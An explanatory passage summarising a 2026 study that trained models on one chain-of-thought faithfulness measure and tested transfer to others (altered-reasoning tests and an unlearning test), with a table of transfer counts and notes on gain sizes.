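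Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of transfer in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They trained three models on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness at a time and tested the trained models on other measures. Four of the measures alter the written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler, and then check the effect on the answer. Another measure intervenes inside the network, like the channel test for image classifiers. It makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. The table shows how often training on one kind of measure improved another.

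| Trained on | Tested on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Altered reasoning | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Altered reasoning and input attributions | 47 of 55 |
| One kind of altered reasoning | Another kind | 96 of 144 |

Improvements transferred more often between the two families than among the four tests that alter the reasoning, although those four look more alike. One likely reason is that the answer should change after an inserted mistake but stay the same after a paraphrase, so a model that becomes more sensitive to its written reasoning can improve on one test and get worse on the other.

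The counts also don't measure the size of the gains, which varied widely. On one dataset, training on the filler test raised the unlearning score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 83% of the gain from training directly on that score. Training on inserted mistakes raised it by only 0.010.
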